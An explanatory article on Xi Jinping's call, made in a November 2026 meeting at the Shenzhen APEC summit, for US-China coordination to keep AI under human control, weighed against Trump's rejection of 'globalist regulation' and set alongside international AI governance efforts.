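# Xi Jinping's call for AI safety cooperation at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

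## The Shenzhen summit and the sources for what was said

On 19 November 2026, in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen, China's president Xi Jinping told US president Donald Trump that their two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and keep the technology under human control. Both men were in Shenzhen for the yearly leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, but Xi made his request in a separate conversation between the two presidents. The main source for it is one sentence in a summary by the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The published text of Xi's speech to the APEC leaders contains nothing about AI safety. A few hours before Xi made his request, Trump had announced at the APEC meeting that the United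 States would reject any "globalist regulation" to control or stifle the most advanced AI models, according to ABC News' *Trump praises 'my friend' Xi ahead of trilateral meeting* (2026).

The views of the American and Chinese governments matter more for AI than those of any other pair, because companies in the two countries build nearly all of the strongest systems. At the end of 2026 the best publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese laboratories trail them by some months but make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two weeks before the summit. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that by 3 December it ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the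 testing firm Artificial Analysis. A limit adopted by only one of the two governments would therefore miss either the most capable models or the best open-weight ones.

### APEC

Twelve governments founded APEC in 1989 to discuss trade and economic policy. China joined in 1991, and the forum now has 21 members, including the United States and Russia (Xinhua, *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community*, 2026). APEC calls its members "economies" rather than countries because Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) have their own seats. India, Britain and the European Union are not members, so even a unanimous APEC position on AI would leave out several governments with a large influence on AI. A bilingual guide from EyeShenzhen lists five levels of work: the leaders' meeting at the top, then ministers, senior officials, committees and working groups, and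 a secretariat.

The forum cannot bind its members. In the joint text from Shenzhen, APEC (2026) describes its principles as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building". In practice, a joint text appears only if every member accepts it, so a single objector can keep a sentence out. A member that later ignores the text faces no penalty. Trump therefore had little to fear from the summit, since the other twenty leaders could not have imposed AI rules on the United States even if they had all wanted to.

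A different APEC member hosts each year. China hosted in Shanghai in 2001 and in Beijing in 2014, so Shenzhen was its third turn. The host chooses the year's theme and chairs the meetings, which begin long before the leaders arrive; APEC scheduled the first technical sessions of 2026 for early February, in Guangzhou. Hosting gave China a good deal of influence over the agenda but no power to overrule other members. The organisers also used the summit to display technology in Shenzhen, the country's showcase technology city, where a humanoid robot served coffee to journalists in the media centre.

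### 17 to 20 November

The week's public discussion of AI began on Tuesday 17 November with a press conference by Chen Xu, a former Chinese ambassador to the United Nations who chaired APEC's senior officials in 2026. Chen told reporters that the members had discussed "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI" in depth and had reached an important consensus on AI-related issues, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He added that they had discussed the role of data in driving AI's growth for the first time. Chen was speaking as chair, but he is also an official of the host government, which had an interest in announcing a consensus. The joint texts that the leaders adopted two days later are better evidence of how much the members agreed.

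On Wednesday, November 18, Xi addressed business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit, a companion event to the leaders' meeting. Associated Press' *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade* (2026), published shortly after 1 p.m. local time, presents open trade and fair growth as the main message from Xi and the other Asian leaders. Trump landed that afternoon, and Xi greeted him in person. Xinhua's *Trump arrives in Shenzhen for APEC meeting* (2026) is timestamped 4:42 p.m.

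Almost everything else happened on Thursday the 19th, but the order takes some care to establish because the news reports use different time zones. ABC News kept a live page in US Eastern time, thirteen hours behind Shenzhen, so its entry on Trump's Thursday morning speech is dated 18 November. A later entry on that page, *Trump departs China aboard Air Force One* (2026), gives the order of the afternoon meetings. CNA's *Xi, Trump and Putin hold unprecedented trilateral talks* (2026) records when the first three-way talks ever held between the leaders of China, the United States and Russia began. *APEC Summit LIVE*, a live blog by Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H (2026) for the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, records when they ended; its times make sense only as Universal Time, eight hours behind Shenzhen. In local time, the day ran roughly as follows.

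| Local time, 19 November | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 11:15 | The APEC leaders pose for a group photograph | ABC News |
| by 11:33 | Trump speaks at the leaders' meeting and rejects "globalist regulation" | ABC News |
| early afternoon | Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, meet for about 40 minutes | ABC News |
| under way by 14:52 | Xi and Trump meet at Kylin Villa | ABC News |
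| about 16:30 | Xi, Trump and Putin begin their talks | CNA |
| about 18:00 | The three-way talks end after 90 minutes | Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H |
| about 18:10 | Xinhua's summary of the Xi–Trump meeting is out | Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H |
| 18:35 | Trump boards his plane | ABC News |

The copy of the Xinhua summary on the People's Daily website is stamped 14:04, which does not fit the other times. The live blog picked up the summary about four hours later, and the Chinese government's website posted it at 18:51. The early stamp is probably an error or left over from a shorter first notice, so it is safer not to use it to time the meeting.

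Trump certainly spoke against international regulation before he sat down with Xi, probably by two or three hours, so he cannot have been answering the request that Xi made that afternoon. He was addressing the assembled APEC leaders, whereas Xi made his request to Trump directly. News coverage can obscure this. The summary at the head of Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), for example, has the two leaders setting out contrasting approaches "at talks in Shenzhen", which suggests that they debated the subject with each other. In the original reports, Trump also uses "superintelligence" where other people say AI. The White House announced in September that he and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

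Trump was back in Washington on the night of the 19th, American time, and held a press briefing at the White House on Friday the 20th. He had not formally taken questions in China, although presidents typically do so on foreign trips, as Ordoñez (2026) points out in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*. So the briefing was reporters' first formal chance after the summit to ask him what he and Xi had agreed.

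### How far to trust each kind of source

The record of these four days consists of speeches, one government's summary of a private meeting, joint declarations, and what officials told journalists afterwards. Much of the disagreement about what happened in Shenzhen comes from overlooking that some of these sources are better evidence than others for a given claim.

Xinhua published an official text of Xi's speech to the APEC leaders, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), at 13:16 the same day. Officials settle the wording of such a text in advance and publish it under the leader's name, so it is excellent evidence of what a government wants on the record. The full text is particularly useful for showing which subjects the speaker's government chose not to raise there, at least in public.

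A published text is less reliable as a transcript, because speakers depart from their scripts and here the words were also translated. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Xi as likening the members to passengers in the same "boat" who should "join forces". In Xinhua's English news report, the boat is a "ship" and the passengers must "unite as one". This difference is unimportant, but the choice of an English word can matter quite a lot in a short phrase about AI that commentators will later rely on heavily.

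Trump's remarks to the same meeting are known from reporters' quotations. The leaders met behind closed doors, but journalists reported the opening speeches. Castillo and Kurtenbach, and separately ABC News, report that he vowed to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI, so there is no serious doubt that he said it.

The public knows about the private meeting between Xi and Trump chiefly from a readout, which is one government's own published summary of a meeting. The other government may not have approved it or even seen it. The publishing government chooses what to include and in what order, and it paraphrases the other leader in words that suit it. A readout is therefore good evidence of what that government wants people to know its own leader said, weaker evidence of what the other leader said, and very weak evidence of how much time a subject took up.

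Most sentences in the Xinhua readout report what Xi said, and a few report what Trump said. One begins "The two sides agreed", but it concerns an action plan for relations between the two countries. The readout attributes the sentence on AI to Xi alone. Within minutes, Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H wrote in their live blog that the two sides had "expressed a shared intent" to address the risks of AI. The two presidents may have shared that intent, but the English readout does not support the claim, and someone who read only the live blog would think Trump had agreed to something.

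The usual way to check one government's account of a meeting is to compare it with the other's. This was possible in September, when Xi visited Washington and the American side issued a summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). No comparable American summary of the Shenzhen meeting seems to have appeared, so the Chinese readout can be checked only against what American officials told the press.

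A joint declaration carries more weight than a readout because every party has agreed to its wording. The three-way talks produced one, which Beijing and Washington both published. Their versions differ only in protocol. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) names Xi first and calls him President. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) names Trump first and calls Xi "State Chairman", a more literal translation of his Chinese title.

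A jointly agreed text leaves out whatever the parties could not agree on, and what remains may commit them to little. In this declaration, the three countries "plan to" produce more refined petroleum, with no quantity given, and "will conduct a dialogue" on nuclear risks, with no date given. Both limitations are likely to be greater in a text that needs the consent of 21 members. On the 19th, the APEC leaders adopted two such texts that bear on technology. Xinhua published the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026) at 21:50, more than three hours after Trump had boarded his plane, and the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) the next afternoon.

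The remaining source is what officials say in interviews and at press conferences once they are home. These officials are named, they go beyond the cautious language of the documents, and journalists can press them for detail. But they speak for one side only, often from memory, and usually want the trip to look like a success. At his briefing on the 20th, for example, Trump told reporters that he had agreed with Xi to draw up common safety rules for AI, a stronger claim than anything in the Chinese readout. In the same appearance, he called the tour perhaps one of the most successful anywhere in the world.

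Reporting and translation can distort such remarks further. Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, translates Trump's remarks into Chinese. Its headline has the two leaders agreeing on safety "measures", but the quotation beneath it refers to safety "rules". A measure may be only a precaution that each side takes for itself, whereas a rule is something a country can break. Such a claim would be evidence of an agreement, and not just of one side's wish to announce one, only if the other government repeated it or the speaker gave terms that outsiders could check, such as a text, a date, or the names of the negotiators.

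## What Xi said in Shenzhen

Xi spoke about AI to three audiences in Shenzhen. He told business executives on 18 November, and APEC leaders the next morning, that AI would help their economies grow. That afternoon he told Trump that AI carried risks which China and the United States should work together to prevent. Beijing published the speeches to the executives and leaders in full, in Chinese and English. The official summary of his request to Trump is only one sentence long, so its exact wording matters a good deal.

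### The speech to business leaders

Xi gave the keynote at the APEC CEO Summit on the morning of the 18th, before Trump landed in China. *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (Xi, 2026) sets out four ways to make the region more prosperous: keep the peace, keep trade open, use innovation to drive growth, and spread the gains more widely. In the part on innovation, Xi said that "large AI models have emerged in large numbers" among APEC's members and that many inventions had reached ordinary households. He urged the members to "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and AI" so that their strengths in innovation would feed economic growth.

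He did not mention AI again. The second half of the speech promoted doing business in China. Xi reported growth of 4.6 percent over the first three quarters of the year and called the country a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, self-driving vehicles and drone delivery. Xinhua's Chinese text is more vivid, with robots going off to work in factories and robot dogs going to the countryside to farm. By "testing", Xi meant trying products out on real streets and real customers in order to improve them. The tests for dangerous abilities that are a standard proposal in AI safety would take place before anyone used the product.

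The end of the speech was also about business. Xi promised foreign companies lower tariffs and wider access to Chinese manufacturing and services. He asked the executives to innovate boldly and look for deals across the region, and invited them to share in China's modernisation. He closed by linking openness, innovation and cooperation, and described innovation as a way to build momentum for growth.

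Xi endorsed a new international organisation, a World Association for Bay Areas Economic Cooperation, which would link coastal economic regions like the one around Shenzhen. He did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, the international AI body that China proposed in 2025. He said that because Asia-Pacific economies differ so much, "taking a uniform approach will not advance cooperation". He was referring to economic cooperation in general, but listeners would not have taken the remark as preparation for common rules on AI.

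### The speech to the APEC leaders

As host, Xi spoke first at the leaders' meeting on the morning of the 19th, according to Xinhua's Chinese chronicle of the week. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2026), he proposed an "Asia-Pacific community" with four pillars: economy and trade, connectivity, innovation, and development. He again placed AI under innovation and again mentioned it twice, calling the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and asking the members to "encourage the broad application of AI".

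In Xinhua's Chinese text of the speech, Xi did not apply the words for "safety" or "governance" to AI. Chinese has a single word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". Xi used it twice, once for the movement of data across borders, which he wanted to be "efficient, convenient and secure", and once for supplies of energy and food. He also used the word for "governance" twice, for data and for corruption.

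Under the pillar of development, Xi referred to "constantly emerging global challenges" and listed areas for joint work, including energy, food, corruption, natural resources and the health of ageing populations. He did not list AI, though this was an obvious place to mention its risks.

Near the end, Xi announced what China itself would contribute:

- 20 million US dollars to support APEC's "practical cooperation"
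- a Center for Asia-Pacific Community Studies in Shenzhen, for policy research and exchanges
- cooperation institutions in areas such as digital technology, cross-border data flow, clean energy and smaller businesses

None of these pledges concerns AI safety. Xi said these institutions were for "innovation-driven and green growth", though an institution for digital technology could also take up AI safety. He named no members, budget or opening date for any of them, and he did not say which projects the 20 million dollars would pay for.

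The silence may partly reflect APEC's role as an economic forum, where leaders usually talk about growth. But the subject was not off limits, since Chen Xu, who chaired the preparatory talks, had already told reporters that the members had discussed the safe deployment of AI. Xi could not have been reacting to Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" either. Official websites give a time of 10:29 for the Chinese text of Xi's speech and 10:51 for the English text, while the first reports of Trump's remarks date from about 11:30. Chinese officials may have expected American resistance and decided in advance to avoid the subject, though nothing in the speech shows this.

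Xi spoke again that morning, giving closing remarks after the other leaders, including Trump, had spoken. The Chinese state broadcaster's website summarises his remarks in three points: have confidence in the Asia-Pacific community, keep to that course, and do practical work that people can see and feel. The summary includes no reply to Trump and doesn't mention AI, but state media may have preferred not to report a public disagreement with an important guest.

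### The sentence to Trump

A few hours later, Xi raised the subject with Trump. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published the official English readout as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese version came first. One copy is timestamped 16:20, shortly before the three-way talks with Putin began, and the embassy's English copy is timestamped 18:00. The AI sentence matches closely in the two versions, though a more literal translation of the Chinese shows one or two differences.

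| Chinese | Official English | More literal English |
|---|---|---|
| 中美应当 | "China and the United States should" | China and the US ought to |
| 加强沟通和协调 | "strengthen communication and coordination" | (the same) |
| 防范人工智能安全风险 | "prevent the security risks of AI" | guard against AI safety or security risks |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | make sure that AI stays under human control throughout |

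Like the rest of the readout, the sentence is a paraphrase and may not be Xi's exact words. Both versions sometimes use the first person ("President Trump and I"), which makes them read like a transcript, but neither puts the AI sentence in quotation marks.

The Chinese sentence opens with 中美, meaning China and the United States. Xi's proposal was for those two countries, not for APEC, the United Nations or the world, although he had spoken about global AI rules in Shanghai in July. He did not mention the companies that build the models, but those companies would have to carry out most of whatever the two governments decided.

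**What they are to do.** Communication means that the governments tell each other things, for example that one of them has found a dangerous flaw in a widely used system. Coordination means that each side also adjusts what it does in response to the other. Neither requires a rule. "Communication and coordination" is also a stock phrase. Xi used the same Chinese words (沟通和协调) later that afternoon, when he told Trump and Putin that their three countries could strengthen "communication and coordination" on energy supplies, according to Xinhua's Chinese readout of the three-way meeting.

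Xi's request on AI was worded slightly more strongly than the ones around it, and it concerns work that the two governments mostly have still to do. The two-country readout says that they "should" act on AI, and it mentions no results so far. On drugs, illegal migration and fraud, it describes cooperation that has already been "quite productive" and "may be further strengthened". On trade, Xi asked for communication but not for coordination.

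The Chinese word Xi used, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, which English speakers who work on AI usually separate. In a safety failure, a system does harm that its makers did not intend, while a security failure involves an attacker, such as a thief who steals a model or a criminal who uses one to break into a bank. The official translators chose "security", so someone who reads only the English will probably think of hackers, spies and weapons.

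The end of the sentence, about keeping AI under human control, fits "safety" better. A stolen model may be entirely under the thief's control, so it would still be under human control. Keeping AI under human control addresses the danger that a system acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, which English speakers would call a safety risk. Xi's officials most likely meant both kinds of risk and did not need to choose, because Chinese uses one word for safety and security.

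Negotiators would eventually have to choose between security and safety. Each government regards the other as one of its main security threats, so neither will readily explain how it protects its best models. Their interests are closer on safety, since a system that escaped its makers' control could harm both countries no matter which one built it.

The verbs also differ, though less. "Prevent" means to stop a risk from arising at all. The Chinese 防范 is closer to "guard against", which implies vigilance and precautions but accepts that some risk will remain.

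Xi's call for human control is the least definite part of the sentence. He had used similar words when he visited Washington in September, and the Shenzhen readout doesn't define them. It leaves open whether the developer, the user, or the government of the country where the system runs should have control, and which systems the demand covers, including whether it covers military ones.

The largest gap is the meaning of "control", particularly next to the word "always". On a strict reading, a person would have to approve each thing an AI system does. Many AI agents on sale today work for hours without such approval, so this reading would rule out a good part of the current market in both countries. On a loose reading, somebody only has to be able to switch the system off, and nearly every system would meet that standard, at least on paper. A government could sign up to the phrase on this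 reading without changing anything. A usable commitment would need something in between, such as a list of decisions that no machine may take alone, or a requirement that operators show they can stop a system that is trying to avoid being stopped.

Xi did not propose a treaty, a joint body, a test that models would have to pass, inspections or a deadline. He also did not mention the line of communication on AI safety that the two governments agreed in September to set up, although it would have been the natural channel for the communication he was asking for. It is unclear from the readout whether the action plan that the two sides agreed to write will cover AI.

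The rest of the readout is no more specific than the sentence on AI. On Taiwan, which Beijing treats as the most sensitive issue between the two countries, Xi asks the American side to "keep doing the right thing". Officials write readouts to signal priorities and tone, and they settle details elsewhere, if at all. The sentence on AI is therefore weak evidence that China has no concrete proposals, though it is good evidence that Beijing chose not to announce any that day.

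### Where the sentence stands in the readout

The English readout gives Xi's side of the conversation in seventeen sentences, and the last is about AI. The first dozen or so cover the relationship as a whole, including how the two countries should get along, why meetings between presidents matter, and how to manage disputes. The next few cover Taiwan, trade, and cooperation on drugs, migrants and fraud.

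AI's position suggests that it was not the main business of the meeting, or at least that Beijing did not want to present it that way. But the space it received suggests that it was not an afterthought either. Once Xi moved from general principles to particular subjects, AI received about as much space as anything else. AI, Taiwan and trade get one sentence each, while drugs, migrants and fraud share two.

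In the readout, which Chinese officials wrote, Trump also talks about AI but uses his preferred name for it, "super intelligence". He says the two sides should "enhance cooperation in farm products, energy, super intelligence and other fields". The Chinese version makes the same distinction, using the ordinary term for artificial intelligence (人工智能) in Xi's part and a literal rendering of "super intelligence" (超级智能) in Trump's. Trump lists AI as one more area in which the countries might do business, and in the readout he neither accepts nor rejects Xi's point about risks and human control.

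In the morning, Xi had presented AI to the APEC leaders as a source of growth, but in the afternoon he warned Trump about its dangers. Trump, in the Chinese account, listed AI between energy and "other fields". Chinese officials paraphrased Trump's remarks, so he may have said more about safety than they reported. But they had little reason to leave out an American president agreeing with Xi, so the readout would probably have mentioned it if Trump had plainly endorsed human control over AI.

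### Xi's other meetings that week

Xi may also have spoken about AI safety at other meetings in Shenzhen, most likely in his talks with visiting leaders on 17 November. *共绘亚太AI合作新图景* (roughly, "Drawing a new picture of Asia-Pacific AI cooperation together", 2026), a short item from the state broadcaster 央视网, reported that AI cooperation had been an important topic in several of those talks. It does not name the leaders or quote Xi. It links the talks to a business seminar held the same day on building an "open and inclusive" environment for AI innovation, so the emphasis appears to have been on development. The item does not report any discussion of safety, though there may have been some.

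AI does not appear in Xinhua's Chinese readout of Xi's meeting with Putin on the 18th. The two presidents spoke about trade, energy, education, visa-free travel and their plans for a multipolar world. Xi's toast at the welcome banquet, as quoted in Xinhua's chronicle, was about Shenzhen. He recalled seeing a small fishing village on his first visit, in 1978, and credited the city's rise to openness, innovation and cooperation.

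The three-way meeting on the afternoon of the 19th is the most revealing comparison, because it was about the danger that great powers pose to the world and to each other. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), Xi told his guests that major countries "shoulder special responsibilities" and called on the three to face global challenges together. He made four points, on mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, cooperation and dialogue. According to the fuller Chinese readout, he said under these points that nuclear war cannot be won and that the three must do everything possible to prevent it. He also said they should keep energy supplies stable and set up arrangements for talking in a crisis, so that misjudgements happen less often and small frictions do not grow.

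A crisis line of that kind could one day carry a warning about an AI system that had gone wrong, but Xi did not suggest this. He does not mention AI in the readout, though he had met Trump in the same city less than two hours earlier. Putin raised the subject, offering to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance, along with trade, energy and food. Xinhua reported that remark by a guest, so it probably would not have left out a similar one by Xi. He seems to have made his request only to Trump.

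## What Trump told the APEC leaders

Trump's remarks at the leaders' meeting were brief, and he spent much of them on the American economy and trade agreements he expected to sign with APEC members. He praised AI, admitted that it has some dangers, and promised that the United States would not let anyone stifle it with "globalist regulation". It isn't clear what regulation he meant, since he named none and no international body was about to impose any on the United States.

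Others in the room shared his enthusiasm. Xi had called AI an engine of growth, and Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told the leaders that it was "the fastest transformation in human history", as Castillo and Kurtenbach report. Her advice to governments was "you snooze, you lose". She attributed much of the 4.6 percent growth in world trade to the boom in AI investment.

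### The passage on AI

*Trump, 80, Rambles in Error-Filled Speech to World Leaders* (Adams, 2026) gives the longest English quotations. This Daily Beast article is hostile to Trump, but its quotations agree closely with those in CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, adds a translated remark in which Trump said he was proud that the United States leads the world in AI. In the quotations below, SI is short for "super intelligence".

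| Claim | Trump's words |
|---|---|
| The United States leads | "we just invented SI" |
| AI is a huge change, and nearly all of it is good | "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution"; "almost completely good" |
| It has dangers that need care | "some bad elements"; "we have to watch it" |
| The United States will block rules that hold it back | "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI"; "we won't allow that to happen, frankly" |

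The United States does have the strongest models, but "invented" overstates its role. Adams points to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who asked in 1950 whether a machine could think. American researchers named the field a few years later and have done much of the work since, alongside researchers in other countries.

Trump was much vaguer about the dangers. By "bad elements" he could have meant cyberattacks, job losses, new weapons or systems that escape their makers' control, and each would need a different response. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) relies on notes from the White House press pool, a small group of reporters who follow the president and share what they record. It points out that the pool's excerpts mention no new executive action, no bill and no specific rule that he wanted withdrawn.

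Still, Trump admitted that AI had dangers and told the leaders to be careful with it, though he also called it nearly perfect. He had not always been willing to acknowledge the dangers. In September, as voters worried about data centres and their jobs, he had accused Democrats of an "AI Hoax", according to Adams. His party went on to lose both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.

In the pool's version, the sentence about regulation begins with "So", as if Trump's opposition to rules followed from the need to manage AI carefully. It would follow only if he also believed that international rules would do more harm than the dangers themselves, or that governments could manage the dangers better on their own. He may well believe both, but he doesn't argue for either in the quotations.

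### "Globalist" or "robust"

News reports disagree about whether Trump opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation of AI. ABC News, the Associated Press, CBS News, Adams and Anadolu Ajansı use "globalist". IANS uses "robust", as does Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report. In Taiwan, 楊's *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」* (2026) reports that he opposed "strict" regulation (嚴格監管), which is probably a translation of "robust".

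If Trump said "robust" rather than "globalist", he was against strong regulation of AI by anyone, including his own government through an act of Congress, and not just against rules from outside the country.

Trump more likely said "globalist" than "robust". More newsrooms reported "globalist", and "robust" may come from one person's notes, because many news organisations use the same pool reports. A reporter typing quickly in a large hall could mishear one word as the other. Trump also uses "globalist" often, and it makes more sense as a warning to foreign leaders. The administration's policy fits either word, since it has opposed strict rules at home as well as abroad.

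Trump generally uses "globalist" for people and institutions that would put international authority above national governments, though he has never defined it precisely. In his 2018 address to the United Nations (UN), he rejected "the ideology of globalism" and said that America would never surrender its sovereignty to an "unelected, unaccountable, global bureaucracy". In that sense, globalist regulation of AI would mean rules that an international body writes and the United States has to follow.

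This definition left Trump free to make agreements with individual governments, and he had already made one. In September he and Xi agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The day after his Shenzhen speech, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

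It also leaves room for non-binding international texts. At the previous APEC summit, in South Korea, the leaders issued a statement calling for a coordinated approach to the changes that AI brings, according to Khaosod English's *APEC Summit Wraps Up After Trump-Xi Agreement on Trade Truce* (2025). Trump had already flown home, but Bessent represented him, and under APEC's consensus rule the statement needed American consent. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, the United States joined China and more than eighty other countries in a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI, which contained no concrete commitments. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

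It is less clear whether Trump opposed national rules. An American law would not be globalist, but he also opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". Read literally, that phrase would cover a safety law passed by Congress, and even his own government's limits on who may buy advanced chips. He probably meant it as a looser way of repeating his point about globalist regulation.

The word "control" can also make the two presidents seem further apart than they were. Trump opposed government controls on the AI industry, while Xi, when he asked that afternoon for AI to stay under human control, meant people's ability to direct the machines. A company that voluntarily builds a reliable off switch has met Xi's request without any regulation. The positions conflict only when a government or group of governments makes the off switch compulsory.

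### The rules he could have had in mind

Trump may have been reacting to a general mood. Castillo and Kurtenbach write that Xi and other Asian leaders had stressed that AI must be fairly shared and regulated, for the sake of financial stability, cybersecurity and equal growth. That description fits some other leaders better than Xi, whose published speeches that week did not ask for regulation of AI. But several international projects did exist in November 2026, and they can be compared with what Trump said.

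In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of forty experts, who serve as individuals and report each year on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and researchers meet regularly to compare their approaches. The Assembly planned the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

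Neither body can bind anyone. The founding resolution calls for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" findings from the panel, so the experts may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. The resolution also excludes military AI from their work. The dialogue can produce a summary of what people said.

The United States opposed the panel anyway. When the Assembly voted on the forty experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate argued that the panel overstepped the UN's role. So the administration objects to some UN work on AI even when it involves no rules, perhaps because it expects advice to turn into rules later. That happened with climate change. Governments set up a scientific panel in 1988, and its first report informed the negotiation of a treaty they signed in 1992.

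On 9 November, ten days before Trump's speech, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They promised to allow outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a signatory could do very little and still claim to have kept its promises.

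The American government did not sign the Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The American decision not to sign is weaker evidence than the country's vote at the UN, because a government can stay out of an initiative for many reasons. The Call would also be an odd target for Trump's anger, because three of America's biggest AI developers chose to sign it, and a voluntary promise by a company is hard to describe as foreign control.

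China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is closer to what Trump described, at least in ambition. Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", ThePrint reported. It could bind only the governments that agreed to be bound, and the United States has shown no interest in joining. ThePrint contrasted the proposal with Washington's rejection of efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. If Trump meant this plan, he was attacking his host's project without naming it. He wanted a friendly meeting with Xi that afternoon, which would have been a good reason not to name it.

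Two other sets of rules are binding, or could be. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States signed it under President Biden. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, which the United States has not done. It also exempts national security and gives the countries that ratify it a good deal of freedom in how they deal with private companies.

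The other is the EU's AI Act, which can cost American companies money. Since August 2025, any company that offers general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever it is based, has had to document how it built them. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. This is regional law, not global regulation, but a critic of globalism might reasonably see it as foreign control, though Trump doesn't mention Europe in his quoted remarks.

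The projects that best fit Trump's phrase had no power over the United States. Only one of the projects has real power over American companies, and it is not global, so he was most likely warning against rules that did not exist yet.

Trump's power to keep his promise that "we won't allow that to happen" also varies. The United States can withhold its consent from an APEC text, and no treaty binds it without its consent. But Trump cannot stop other countries from agreeing on rules among themselves, or from applying their own laws to American companies on their own territory. He can only pressure them, as he did in August 2025 when he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

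### The policy behind the speech

Most of what Trump said about regulation was over a year old. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. It proposed to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and lead the world in AI diplomacy and security. Its section on diplomacy criticised international bodies for too often supporting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

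The plan called for American officials to argue inside those bodies for an approach to AI governance that favoured innovation and American values, and did not recommend leaving them. Under the plan, a government centre for AI standards would also help test the most advanced systems for risks to national security, such as assistance with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Two months later, on 24 September 2025, Kratsios took a harder tone at the UN Security Council. He said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" and that nations should keep their independence. He also dismissed concern about "so-called existential risk", the idea that AI could destroy humanity, as an ideological fixation that impeded progress. In Shenzhen, Trump's reference to "bad elements" was a slight retreat from that position.

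Trump had taken a slightly different position at the UN the day before Kratsios spoke. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system for checking compliance "that everyone can trust". He was proposing to use AI to enforce a treaty, not to make a treaty about AI. But he evidently does not object to international rules when they deal with a danger he takes seriously and America leads the work.

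The administration has mostly tried to prevent regulation at home too. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. In late 2026 Congress was still arguing about what the standard should contain. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a dangerous model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. After the midterms, the content of the standard was likely to depend much more on Democrats.

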